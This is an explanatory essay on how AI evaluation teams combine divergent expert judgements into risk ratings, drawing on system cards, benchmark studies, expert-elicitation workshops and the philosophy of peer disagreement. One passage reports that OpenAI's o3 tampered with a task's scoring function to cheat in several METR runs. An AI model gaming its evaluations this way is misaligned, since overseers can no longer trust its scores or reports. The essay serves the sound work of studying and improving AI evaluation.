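# How evaluation teams reconcile divergent risk judgements about an AI model

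## From test results to a risk level

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Evaluators, some from inside the company and some from outside, judge what the results imply about risk. They often read the same results differently, but the company has to settle on one official rating because the rating decides which safeguards the model needs. Teams reach that rating partly by following company rules, but they also face the general problem of combining different judgements, which researchers on group judgement and expert estimation have studied for decades.

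The companies mostly wrote the rules themselves. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research nonprofit that also tests models, counted twelve companies with a published policy on severe risks. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, which describe levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. OpenAI has two in each area of harm it tracks, "High" and "Critical". Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI may release a High model only with robust safeguards, and a Critical model also needs them during development. A model's rating in one area of harm is its risk level.

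### What the testing produces

Much of the evidence consists of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with automatic grading. Testers usually compare the model's score with that of human specialists. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The hardest of the common ones is the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity group SecureBio, on which expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% in their own specialities. In one pre-release assessment, SecureBio found that a model checkpoint outscored every human expert on this test. Ho and Berg consider a low score on such tests a good sign that a model adds little risk, but they call a high score highly ambiguous.

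Trials with human participants more directly measure uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. They compare a group that works with the model to one that has the internet alone. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the results of two such trials. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. (If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have.) In the other, 153 participants did the laboratory work itself, and access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed it.

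Even after a clean trial, evaluators must still decide how much uplift is too much. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the threshold for significant added risk at five times the internet-only result. Ho and Berg pointed out that the internet-only result was 25%, which puts the threshold at 125%, and that Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores.

Expert ratings are less precise but often more detailed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the developer's report published alongside the model, describes a panel of seven biosafety and biosecurity experts who each spent three to five hours with the model. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They saw the largest benefit for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and the model's errors could set even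 semi-experienced people back months and thousands of dollars. But the experts also thought the real threat was a resourceful novice who persists, so an evaluator could cite the panel to support either a higher or a lower risk level.

Evaluators often discover that a score is wrong by reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 on a programming task that rewarded faster code, the model successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 experiments. METR scored successful cheating of this kind as zero. That rule is sensible, but it is a human decision that already affects the score later readers see.

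### One score, followed to the end

OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, published in April 2025, describes a test of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI converted 108 multiple-choice questions from the public benchmark ProtocolQA into open questions. Each question describes a published protocol with a serious error inserted and what happened when someone followed it, and test-takers had to give the fix. Nineteen PhD scientists with laboratory experience also took the test. Their median score was 42% and their consensus baseline was 54%. A version of o3 with web browsing, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful even with unsafe requests, scored 43%.

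An evaluator uses the score to make a claim about ability, such as that o3 troubleshoots protocols about as well as a typical PhD scientist. That claim holds only if the model worked out the answers rather than finding them online. In July, OpenAI reported that further work to remove such contamination had pushed o3's result below the 42% median. Scores can also understate ability. OpenAI describes all its results as a lower bound because better prompts or tools might bring out more. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, reports in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better technique, and the model's performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

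The next claim is about harm in the world, and it is the furthest from the test results. The distance between what a test measures and the harm it is meant to indicate is called the inference gap. Ho and Berg note that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol, and that nobody knows how well the inserted errors resemble real ones. An attacker also needs manual skill, equipment and materials, none of which a written test measures. Ho and Berg think sceptics overstate the point about manual skill at least somewhat, since expert virologists do not seem to rank it well above other obstacles, and quite a few people already have access to a laboratory.

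Evaluators who agree on the likely harm may still disagree about whether it meets a threshold, depending on how they read the wording. OpenAI's threshold doesn't quantify "meaningful". It also uses a 2021 baseline, so help still counts even if a novice could already get it from other chatbots. An evaluator who asks what the model adds to today's tools is therefore answering a different question from OpenAI's. Anthropic's threshold at the time, as METR quotes it, referred to helping people create or obtain weapons and deploy them. Someone who believed that a model helps with making an agent but not with releasing it could put it above OpenAI's threshold and below Anthropic's.

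Setting the risk level involves choosing how to handle uncertainty. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows established standards in separating risk analysis, which estimates likelihood and consequences, from risk evaluation, which decides what is acceptable. Two people can agree on the analysis and still disagree about what is acceptable. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) proposes that companies base levels on expected harm, with estimates of who might misuse a model and in what circumstances. Most companies still rely on capability tests, which are easier to run but leave evaluators to make those estimates without writing them down.

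### Who judges along the way

The testing team makes the first judgements when it chooses the tasks, the model's tools and the number of attempts. At OpenAI, an in-house specialist decided which hacking challenges counted as high-school, collegiate or professional level, and the company's finding on cyber risk relied on the professional ones. Subject experts write questions and marking schemes, supply the human baselines and rate the model's answers, but their knowledge rarely covers the whole problem. OpenAI observed in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that most people skilled at breaking a model's defences lack expertise in biological risk, and that most biologists have little experience of breaking defences.

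The results then go to an internal review group. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different functions. It concluded that o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in any area. Under the 2025 framework, the group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new framework was on the way. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* had also reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company disputes.

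Outside reviewers of a developer's risk argument have very unequal access to evidence. Some see only the published system card, while METR had 15 days with earlier versions of o3 and o4-mini and saw a subset of OpenAI's internal results. METR did not think its own results showed significant catastrophic risk from o3, but it warned that testing a finished model supports only limited assurances. The security firm Pattern Labs judged that o3 would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help.

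### The "on the cusp" dispute of 2025

Stein-Perlman was in that last position. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) rated a research tool released that February "Medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The company's rules at the time allowed it to deploy only models rated Medium or below after safeguards. It nonetheless wrote that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In April it repeated the sentence for o3 and o4-mini, which it placed below High, and added that it expected models to reach the High threshold in the near future.

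In June Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI had not explained how it knew the line was still ahead. It had not said what result would change its mind, or how it translated scores into uplift. The results, he wrote, "certainly don't seem to rule it out". He added that on three of the four biology tests the models matched or substantially outperformed the expert baseline. The figures that OpenAI published are more mixed than that:

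| Test | Human baseline | o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on making a biological threat | None given | Versions without refusals scored above 20% at every stage; OpenAI considered the test nearly too easy |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | 40% (average) | All above, as was the older GPT-4o |
| ProtocolQA, 108 open questions | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | One version above the median, none above the consensus |
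| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% (80th-percentile PhD), 80% (consensus) | All plotted versions above 63%, none above 80% |

So the description of the scores is too strong, but the main objection still holds. OpenAI's one reason for reassurance was that the models help experts, who already know a great deal. That is a reason to worry less about experts, but it doesn't explain why novices would gain too little to count, and High is defined in terms of novices.

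Ho and Berg reviewed the published biological tests of eight developers that same month. They found no strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but also found that nobody could rule it out. On that reading, Stein-Perlman and OpenAI could both have been right about the evidence while disagreeing about who had the burden of proof. Anthropic had faced the same uncertainty in May and made the opposite choice, switching on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly exclude the risk.

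OpenAI soon did the same. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), OpenAI's head of safety systems expected some of o3's successors to reach High. On 17 July the company treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI explained that a series of minor improvements can add up to crossing the threshold. After the ProtocolQA correction, the agent was on the same side of every human baseline in the table as o3. The new evidence included the expert ratings and an assessment by SecureBio, which found that the agent could make some steps easier for a malicious user. But much of the change in risk level came from how OpenAI chose to treat its uncertainty.

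GPT-5 followed in August, and Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, listed it among the models that developers now said might have dangerous biological abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that the company at first believed its Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity and, after further tests, came to believe that it does.

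### Noise and grading errors

Some apparent disputes about risk are really about measurement. A model's answers vary between attempts, so its score varies between runs. OpenAI reports 95% confidence intervals for this variation, which it calculates by repeatedly resampling the model's attempts at each question. It acknowledges that these intervals can be too narrow because they don't account for chance in which questions are on the test. If the 108 ProtocolQA questions were a random draw from all such questions, a score of 43% would have a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. The gap between o3's 43% and the scientists' 42% is about one question, so evaluators would need more questions and more scientists to tell whether o3 beat the median PhD.

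Automated graders add another source of error. OpenAI had one of its own models, o1-preview, mark the long-form biology answers, checked its marks against those of a trusted biosecurity expert, and adjusted the marking scheme in response to the expert's feedback. Changing the grader can also move scores while the tested model stays the same. When OpenAI made the grader for a multilingual test stricter, it estimated that an earlier model would have scored around 3% lower in each language. Two grading models may well mark the same answer differently, but this is not a disagreement about whether the tested model is dangerous, and a specialist who reads the answer can usually settle which mark is right. If two specialists would themselves mark the answer differently, a better grading model will not resolve their disagreement.

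## Finding out what the evaluators disagree about

Two specialists who give a model different risk levels may have understood the question differently, or one may have seen evidence that the other hasn't. If they understand the question the same way and have the same evidence, they may still disagree about what the results imply for the real world, or about how much risk is acceptable. A team can usually find the cause by changing one of these factors at a time and asking for the judgement again.

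| Source of the disagreement | Test | What can resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| People read the question differently | Each person writes down the question they answered, including who the attacker is and what they are comparing the model with. The team agrees on one wording and asks again. | Rewording |
| People hold different evidence | Each person lists what they relied on. They exchange it and estimate again. | Sharing |
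| People take the same evidence to mean different things for the real world | Everyone estimates the chance of harm given one stated test result. | New measurements, closer to the harm |
| People apply different standards of acceptable risk | Everyone supposes the same chance of harm and states whether the model needs stronger safeguards. | Only a decision |

The list combines distinctions from separate studies of expert panels and is not any one developer's procedure. The order matters because an earlier problem can look like a later one. For example, two evaluators might both put the chance of a successful attack at 10%, but one means per attempt and the other means per year. If they then disagree about whether the model needs stronger safeguards, they will seem to have different standards, even though they haven't yet agreed on the question.

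Outside reviewers often cannot see a developer's internal results, and some material is unsafe to publish. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) withheld the full scenarios from *SAFE-Teen*, their test of how safely chatbots respond to teenagers, because some include requests for suicide methods or disclosures of abuse. Evaluators who have seen withheld evidence can at least tell the others how far it moved their own estimates, so the others know how much of the disagreement comes from evidence they lack.

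### Disagreement about the question

A team can check the wording of its scoring guide before anyone rates a model. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), clinical and other professionals marked whether they agreed with each definition in a scoring guide, separately from the scoring of any conversations. The guide defines five levels of risk to the user. At least 83% of the professionals accepted four of the definitions, but only 66.7% accepted the definition of "Early Signs", the level on the unclear boundary between ordinary distress and the first clinical warning signs. Without this check, the same problem could have appeared later as disagreement about particular conversations, where it would have been harder to trace.

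Even in a large panel, experts can interpret the same question differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise. One risk was harm to AI systems themselves. The severity scale had no category for this, so the instructions told experts to adapt the one for human and civil rights. Several experts explained that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing rather than a view of the risk's importance. When rating who was responsible for addressing the risk, some experts considered harm to AI systems, while others considered harm to humans. Saeri and colleagues left these ratings out of their main figures and warned readers not to interpret the low scores as a judgement that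 the risk is unimportant.

The same study's scale for financial loss had a less obvious gap. "Severe" ended at $10 billion and "catastrophic" started at $100 billion, so two experts who both expected a $50 billion loss could have chosen different levels. OpenAI's High threshold leaves the same kind of room for disagreement because it doesn't quantify "meaningful".

### The Cybench workshop

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a small experiment in which they showed all the experts the same test results. The results came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges that records how quickly the fastest human team solved each one. In their scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing messages to a large American company, installs malware on its systems, and steals data or money. The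 experts estimated only the chance that the group successfully develops and deploys the malware, assuming the phishing has worked and the group has access to the model. The researchers gave everyone a baseline of 25%, which professional forecasters in an earlier study had estimated as the chance without a model.

The experts considered five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty. The fastest human team had needed seven minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest the model could solve and estimated the group's chance of success. They worked in two panels and followed the IDEA procedure, in which people estimate alone, discuss and then revise without having to agree. They spent 15 minutes on each task, including five minutes of discussion.

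Nine experts took part, and seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded two people because conversations after the workshop confirmed that they had misread the question. The published table lists estimates from seven experts, five of whom answered for all five tasks. It may therefore already leave out the two who were excluded, but the paper doesn't identify them.

Overall, the experts thought that the models of the time raised the group's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The second range is wide largely because the two groups had settled on different views of what the tasks show.

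Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a great deal. It also thought the harder tasks were nearly as complicated as real malware development. Group B regarded the tasks as isolated puzzles. Real malware development involves many connected problems, so a model could solve the puzzles and still be of little help to criminals. Group B also thought few people know how to use a language model effectively for this kind of work.

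The table shows how discussion changed the estimates for the second task, a program with a flaw that an attacker can exploit. It uses the figures for all seven listed experts. The means, ranges and gaps were calculated from those figures and don't appear in the paper.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap between means |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | 55%, 40%, 35%, 42% | 27%, 25.1%, 30% | |
| Mean | 43.0% | 27.4% | 15.6 points |
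| Range | 20 points | 4.9 points | |
| Estimates after discussion | 45%, 41%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% | |
| Mean | 41.5% | 27.7% | 13.8 points |
| Range | 10 points | 1 point | |

Discussion halved the range of estimates in Group A and nearly eliminated it in Group B, but it barely narrowed the gap between the groups. Someone who saw only one group's final estimates could easily have thought that the experts agreed. The gap was larger for the hardest task, where Group A's final mean was about 72% and Group B's was 38%, although only five experts were still giving estimates by then. A larger gap there would make sense if the groups disagreed about how closely the tasks resemble real attacks, since that question matters more when the model can solve more of the tasks.

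The groups never discussed the tasks with each other, so the workshop doesn't show that the gap would have survived if they had explained their reasoning to each other. Discussion within the groups may even have helped create the gap. On the last task, one member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about difficulty and more about whether the challenge was "representative of a real network environment". With three or four people in a group, it is impossible to tell whether the groups differed from the start or came to differ through their internal discussions.

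Some of the other disagreement arose because experts understood the question differently. On the easiest task, one expert in Group B first estimated 75%, while the other six gave estimates between 25% and 35%. After five minutes of discussion, this expert changed the estimate to 30%. The expert gave no reason, but a misunderstanding is the most likely explanation. Participants also asked how well defended the target was, how long the attackers had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Murray and colleagues noticed that experts were assuming different answers to these questions.

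Even the main split may partly come from the wording. The scenario didn't specify how skilled the average criminal group is at using language models, and participants asked about this. Group A may have pictured attackers who lacked technical skill but could use a model well, while Group B may have pictured attackers who couldn't use one well. If so, a fuller description of the attackers would have brought the groups closer without any new evidence about AI, though they would still have disagreed about whether puzzles resemble real attacks.

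The researchers concluded that building more hacking challenges of this kind won't help on that point. They recommend tests that come closer to the real harm, such as uplift trials, and studies of why experts disagree about whether a test is valid. Their workshop was a pilot with very little time for reading, and some participants felt that the rising order of difficulty pushed their estimates up. Those problems make the percentages unreliable, but they affected both groups, so they don't explain why the groups disagreed.

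### Locating the crux with numbers

The Cybench experts gave one number for a step that has several parts. If two people split an estimate into its parts, they can see which part causes their disagreement. For example, evaluators A and B might be judging the chance that a criminal group produces working malware with a model's help. They estimate each part on the assumption that the earlier parts have succeeded, and the numbers are invented.

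| Part | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| The group gets the model to cooperate | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The model solves the separate technical problems | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The group turns the solutions into malware that works on a real network | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| All three, multiplied together | 36% | 6.3% |

To find the crux, B can try A's figures one at a time. With A's figure for the technical problems, B's total rises from 6.3% to 7.2%. With A's figure for making the malware work on a real network, it rises from 6.3% to 31.5%, which closes most of the gap with A's 36%. Making the malware work on a real network is the crux, and the team would waste time arguing about whether the model's chance of solving the technical problems is 0.7 or 0.8.

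The team should also check whether the difference affects the decision. If the team requires stronger safeguards at a 20% chance of success, A's and B's estimates fall on opposite sides of that threshold, and B would switch sides by adopting A's last figure. If the threshold is 5%, both evaluators already support the safeguards, so they can agree on the risk level without agreeing about real networks.

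This method only works if both evaluators accept the same list of parts. A list that leaves out another route to the same harm makes the totals too low, and an evaluator who has that route in mind will seem to be exaggerating. Evaluators can also count the same doubt twice. For example, B might give a low figure for the last part because the model may fail at the technical problems, even though B already allowed for that in the previous part.

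Once A and B know where they differ, they can repeat the four tests on that part alone. They may have different network defences in mind, or A may have read reports of real attacks that B hasn't seen. If neither explains the disagreement, the team could run an uplift trial in which people try to build working malware in a realistic practice network. The trial would be expensive, but it would measure the part they disagree about.

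### When experts share a scale and still disagree

Nobody in the Cybench workshop had to judge what level of risk was acceptable. The experts' own standards mattered more in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), in which three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. Four models each wrote 90 of the answers, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written which.

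The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and rating practice examples. Each then rated every answer alone, from 1 to 5, on eight qualities. These included the severity and likelihood of harm, correctness, empathy, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the answer communicated the limits of an AI's role. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes about how they had judged the answers.

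Agreement was poor on all eight qualities. The researchers mainly used the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or chance. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and values below 0.40 are poor under a common guideline. The average of the three psychiatrists' ratings was more reliable, with correlations between 0.223 and 0.556, but none of these counts as good under the guideline.

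A second measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For boundaries it was −0.203, which seems to reflect a steady difference in how strict the psychiatrists were. One gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, while another spread their ratings across 3, 4 and 5. Such a difference is enough to make alpha negative, even if nobody ranks the answers in the opposite order. The researchers instead read the negative alpha as evidence that when one psychiatrist rated an answer high, the others tended to rate it low.

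The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide than about answers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Their ratings deviated from one another by an average of 0.598 points on suicide and 0.461 on ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed subjects, although answers that might reinforce hallucinations have a slightly higher average in their table, at 0.602.

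In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different priority. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and usually accepted an answer that avoided active harm. Another cared most about whether the person would seek help, and thought a cold but safe answer could drive them away. The psychiatrist who had given nearly every answer a 2 for boundaries emphasised cultural context and wanted chatbots to say explicitly that they were AI and not a professional. The first psychiatrist thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

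### Would adjudication have helped?

The usual remedy for such disagreement is adjudication, in which the raters discuss each disputed item until they agree on a rating, or another expert decides it. Jafari and colleagues doubt that this would work, for three reasons. The psychiatrists had already had a calibration session, and a longer one might only have taught them to conform. Their disagreement came from different clinical philosophies, not confusion about the scale, so one of them would have had to give up a defensible position. And adjudication assumes that there is a correct answer, whereas one psychiatrist said, "There's no blood test for a good response."

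The first reason is weaker than it looks. A single 90-minute session is short for eight scales. Mock and colleagues refined their 22 safety criteria over 11 rounds of review, discussion and scoring with clinicians. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) also reports much better agreement on a similar subject. Six trained clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, many involving suicide risk, using a form with 30 separately defined items. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and the researchers monitored agreement and gave feedback after every 30 conversations. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians gave the same rating in 74.7% of cases.

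That result calls for caution because the clinicians and researchers all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test. People who share an employer may also share habits of judgement, which fits the worry about conformity. The form also covers fairly specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts when it needed to, and clinicians can agree that it did this without agreeing about how much it matters.

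The form also removes one of the disputes from the psychiatrist study. It treats a chatbot's failure to state that it is an AI as "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause direct harm. A clinician who considers that failure serious would still have to give it the milder rating. So a detailed form can produce reliable ratings, but raters agree partly because the people who wrote the form have already chosen the standard. A developer that writes detailed criteria for a risk level makes the same kind of choice, and evaluators need a chance to object to it before scoring starts.

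The second reason is partly right. The interviews show a real difference of opinion about what a chatbot owes its users, but the scale made it look larger. A 2 for boundaries meant that an answer had no disclaimer and also overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 meant that it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care when needed. Neither description fits an answer that recommends professional care, doesn't overstep and has no disclaimer. A psychiatrist could reasonably give such an answer a 2 for the missing disclaimer or a 4 for the sensible referral. Of the 170 answers that the safety-first psychiatrist gave a 4, the one who wanted explicit disclaimers gave 163 a 2.

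The evaluation would have worked better with two separate questions, one on whether the answer states that it comes from an AI and one on whether it oversteps. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed on the first almost every time. They could then have debated a single question about standards, whether a disclaimer is necessary, instead of having 360 separate disagreements about ratings.

The harm scales have a similar problem. In the printed version, 5 means no foreseeable harm. Yet the researchers interpret one psychiatrist's high averages, 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, as a sign that this person saw more harm than the others. They use this to argue that the psychiatrist had a coherent and demanding outlook. If the psychiatrist used the scales as printed, this person was the strictest about boundaries but the least worried about harm. If the psychiatrist used them backwards,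 the ratings reflect a misreading that better instructions could have prevented. Each psychiatrist also rated each answer only once, so nobody knows how much their own ratings would have changed a week later.

As for the third reason, there are relevant facts even without a blood test. The psychiatrist who worried about cold answers was predicting what people do after reading them. Researchers could test that prediction by following up with users, although the study would be slow and would need strong protections for the participants. Whether frequent disclaimers reduce overreliance, or put off people who have nowhere else to turn, is also partly a factual question. Better evidence could narrow the disagreement, but the psychiatrists would still have to decide how to weigh one group of users against another.

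The researchers also tried the exercise on more than 100 psychiatrists in a poll at a professional meeting, and the answers split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, according to Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*. This makes it less likely that the original three were unusual. But an informal poll can't show whether the psychiatrists read the scale differently or held different values, so it adds little to the case against adjudication. The researchers list as a limitation of their study that further calibration might have reduced the differences.

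Adjudication can also be useful when nobody changes their rating. The interviews took at most an hour per person and uncovered the dispute about disclaimers, which nobody could have explained from the numbers alone. An evaluation team could hold the same kind of interview whenever two people's ratings differ widely, and ask what each person was looking for before asking either to change their rating.

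### Facts and standards

Saeri and colleagues similarly distinguish disagreements that evidence could settle from those it couldn't. Between September and November 2025, their panel rated how severe each risk was, who was vulnerable to it and who was responsible for addressing it. Experts rated only areas they knew, and 214 of the 272 completed all three rounds. The researchers describe the remaining disagreement about vulnerability as largely empirical, because better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to a risk, and the disagreement about responsibility as largely normative. For example, more data won't settle a disagreement over whether companies that supply computing power should answer for harm that other companies' models cause.

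The distinction is useful, but it is the researchers' interpretation, which the study didn't test. They defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for a single rating. Obligation is a question of values, while a company's ability to reduce a risk and its contribution to the harm are largely questions of fact. Two experts who rated a company differently could have disagreed about any of the three. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate them. Three separate ratings would have shown how much of the disagreement was about values.

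Experts disagreed most about the extremes of severity when they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Their average expectations were fairly close, but they differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. For dangerous AI capabilities, the panel's mean estimate was a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) within five years if current practices continued. The probability of catastrophe is a question of fact, but there are few past cases to learn from, and the evidence that would settle it may arrive only after the harm. An evaluation team may therefore have to treat some factual disagreements as unresolvable when it makes its decision.

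The panel's estimates also show why a team should ask about standards separately. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a chance that high as intolerable, but the experts hadn't voted on what was tolerable. One expert could accept the 10% figure and still think AI's benefits justify it, while another could find a 1% chance unacceptable. Asking both to suppose the same probability would reveal this difference in a few minutes. The team would then need a rule for choosing between their standards, since neither expert has made a mistake that more evidence could correct.

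## Whether the evaluators are equally expert

When a virologist who has never trained a model and a machine-learning engineer who has never grown a virus disagree about a biology result, each has a reason to doubt the other. Once the team knows which part of the argument they disagree about, it has to judge whether one of them is more likely to be right about that part, and how much more likely.

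Philosophers have mostly studied disagreements between epistemic peers, people who are equally well placed to judge a question. Justin (2025) describes two definitions of the term in *More Hope for Conciliationism*. Adam Elga counts two people as peers if they are equally likely to be correct about the question. Thomas Kelly defines peers by what good judgement depends on, so they must have equal access to the evidence and be equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. Other philosophers add background knowledge and time spent on the question.

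Two evaluators can be peers under one definition but not the other. The virologist and the engineer may have read the same system card with equal care, but their background knowledge differs too much for them to be peers under the longer list. They could still be equally likely to reach the right overall answer, if the engineer's advantage on one part makes up for the virologist's advantage on another. Under either definition, two people who are peers on one question may not be peers on the next.

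Justin also separates accuracy from rationality. Two people who start from different assumptions can both reason well and reach different estimates, but at most one of them can be accurate. When evaluators disagree about how much risk is acceptable, there may be no accurate answer, and knowing more virology doesn't give an evaluator's view more weight.

### What peers should do when they disagree

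Suppose the virologist and the engineer really are equally expert at judging whether a model's score on a troubleshooting test means that the model would help a novice. The virologist puts the chance at 10% and the engineer at 30%.

Elga argued in 2007 that each evaluator should give the other's opinion the same weight as their own. In the simplest version, both move to 20%. Justin explains Elga's argument with two copy-editors who have similar records, check the same articles and have no independent way to find out who is right. Suppose that each time they disagree, one of them is 70% confident of being right. After 20 disagreements, this editor will expect to have been right about 14 times and will conclude that the other is worse at the job, although nobody has checked any of the answers. Elga calls that result absurd. An evaluator who always favours their own judgement over a colleague's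 can come to believe they are the better evaluator in the same way.

David Christensen, also writing in 2007, agrees that peers should move towards each other, which is known as conciliation. He is also associated with the rule that a reason to discount a peer must be independent of the reasoning that led to the disputed belief. The virologist, who thinks the score means little, therefore can't conclude that the engineer is bad at reading biology results just because the engineer disagrees. But the virologist could object that the engineer never read how the questions were written, because that would be a fault whichever of them was right.

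Kelly thinks the rule is too strict. In Justin's version of his counterexample, a normally reliable colleague announces that the Black Death never happened. The natural reason to dismiss the colleague is the overwhelming evidence that it did happen, which the rule seems to exclude. Christensen replies that a disagreement this strange has other likely explanations, such as a joke or a lost bet, and those are independent. Justin would narrow the rule so that people set aside only the reasoning the disagreement calls into question. The virologist would then set aside the inference from this one score and keep everything else they know about laboratory work.

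Kelly holds the total evidence view, on which the right response to disagreement depends on the original evidence as well as on the fact that a peer disagrees. If both evaluators read the transcripts, and the virologist correctly noticed that the model had copied some answers from the internet, the virologist has less reason to change their judgement than the engineer has. Kelly objects that conciliation would have people ignore such evidence. The view favours the better reading of the transcripts, but a team can't use it to identify that reading, because the engineer also believes their own reading is correct. It does give the team a good reason to go back to the transcripts before averaging their judgements.

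The remaining position is steadfastness, which Betts (2023), in *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment*, defines as the view that people may rationally keep their original beliefs after learning that a peer disagrees. One argument for it is that the same evidence can reasonably support different conclusions. The virologist would stay at 10% and the engineer at 30%. The team would have no shared estimate, but whoever chooses the risk level could see the disagreement, which would be hidden if both had moved to 20% without saying so.

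Many scientists say they lean towards steadfastness when their peers disagree with them. Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, surveyed 3,367 climate scientists, climate policy experts, astrophysicists, students and university alumni. One of their two questionnaires asked whether disagreement with equally well-informed experts sometimes made respondents less confident. Every group except the astrophysicists was disinclined to move towards its peers' views. The tendency was mild, at least among climate scientists, who averaged 3.6 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral.

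Climate scientists were also more likely than astrophysicists to doubt that experts who reject the dominant theories are well informed. This nearly breaks Christensen's rule, although Beebe and colleagues point out that climate scientists often face pundits who pose as experts. They think the astrophysicists may have been more tolerant because they study cosmic rays, on which data are sparse. Evaluators of dangerous AI capabilities face both sparse data and public controversy, so it is hard to guess which group they would resemble.

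### Peers on one step and not on another

The virologist and the engineer can split the estimate into parts, as in the earlier malware example, instead of deciding whether they are equally expert on the whole question. The numbers are again invented, and each part again assumes that the earlier ones hold.

| Part | Engineer | Virologist | Who is better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score reflects real ability and not answers found online | 0.9 | 0.6 | Engineer |
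| That ability extends to the faults that arise in real laboratory work | 0.6 | 0.3 | Virologist |
| A novice would understand the model's advice and act on it correctly | 0.5 | 0.4 | Neither |
| All three, multiplied together | 27% | 7.2% | |

The engineer knows how test questions leak into training data and how a model behaves when it can search the web. The virologist knows what goes wrong in lab work. On the third part, they are about equally expert, since both may have read the same published trials and neither may have watched novices work with a model. If the team uses the engineer's figure for the first part, the virologist's for the second and the average of the two for the third, the total is about 12%. Weighting their two totals equally would give 17%.

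Splitting the estimate can also uncover a problem when two people seem to agree. Suppose the engineer had given 0.9 and 0.1 for the first two parts, while the virologist had given 0.2 and 0.5. Their results for those parts would be 9% and 10%, and nobody would see a need to discuss them. But if each of them is right about their own field, the answer is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. Both results would then be far too low, because each person underestimated the part in the other's field, and by similar factors.

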